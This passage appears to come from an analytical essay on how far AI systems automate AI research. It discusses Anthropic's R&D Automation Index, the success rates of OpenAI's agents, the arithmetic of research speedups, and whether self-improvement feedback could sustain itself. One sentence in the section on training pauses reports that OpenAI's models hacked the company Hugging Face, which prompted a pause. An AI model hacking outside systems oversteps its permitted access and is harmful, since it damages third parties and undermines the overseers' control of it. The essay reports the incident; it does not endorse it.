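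Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers spend their time, since the first table's estimates for coding run from 17% to 83%. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track this, along with staff numbers and how they divide their computing power, but warn that no single measure is enough.

### When Claude leads the work

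Anthropic has published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

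In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much work people hand over, not how much faster they finish. If the 26% of work handed over took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. In practice the gain is smaller because people still supervise the AI. The same calculation gives twice the speed at 50% and ten times at 90%, so later rises in the index could matter much more.

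The steep rise could reflect only a modest improvement in Claude's ability, if that improvement moved many tasks from the level where AI collaborates to the level where it leads. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure AI's role in R&D, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

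Naam's reading of OpenAI's records suggests much less progress. He estimates that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has stayed near 15 minutes. On longer tasks, the agents fail too often for people to rely on them without checking their work.

Unreliable agents can still save time, though. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task alone if the agent fails. In March 2026, when OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of about this length, the researcher would have spent an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours per task, a saving of 6%. In October, when the success rate was 46%, the average would have been 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking took an hour, using the agent would have wasted time in March but saved 13% in October. AI's contribution to research could therefore have grown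 substantially while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

### Could the acceleration feed itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the next models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. But new ideas tend to get harder to find. Suppose each ten-point gain on the ECI takes 30% more research than the last, and the better models make research 20% faster. The next ten points then take 1.3 / 1.2 = 1.08 times as long, so progress slows despite AI's help unless companies add more people or computing power. If the better models instead make research 40% faster, each gain takes only 0.93 times as long as the last, and progress keeps speeding up even without those additions.

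Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. There could still have been a real acceleration at Anthropic, because AI can make research faster without making each advance come sooner than the last. In that case, the faster pace would depend on growth in computing power.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration has limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time between one model and the better model it helps to build shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training and testing a new model still takes weeks or months, so the most extreme growth curves are poor guides to the next few years.

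### What the training pauses could do to the trend

Progress could also slow if companies choose to stop training. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported in August 2026 that this pause had lasted two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models.

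Pauses of this length are hard to see on a chart. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises about half a point in two weeks, which is less than the usual error in one model's score. The effect may also appear months later, when the delayed models go on sale. Outsiders can't tell how much the pauses delayed GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing when OpenAI finished training it.

Longer pauses in training could look like a technical limit. If every leading company stopped training for three months in 2027, the frontier might gain 10.5 points that year instead of 14. Someone looking only at the scores could mistake this for the slowdown Ord forecast for that year. The loss might be smaller if researchers kept developing methods during the pause and used them once training resumed.

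The years after a pause should help to show whether the pause caused a slowdown or RL had reached its limit. If companies resumed training under the same conditions, the old pace should return, with the trend line a few points lower. If RL had reached its limit, the slower pace should continue. New safety rules could also slow training permanently, so companies would need to publish when they paused and how much computing power they used afterwards.
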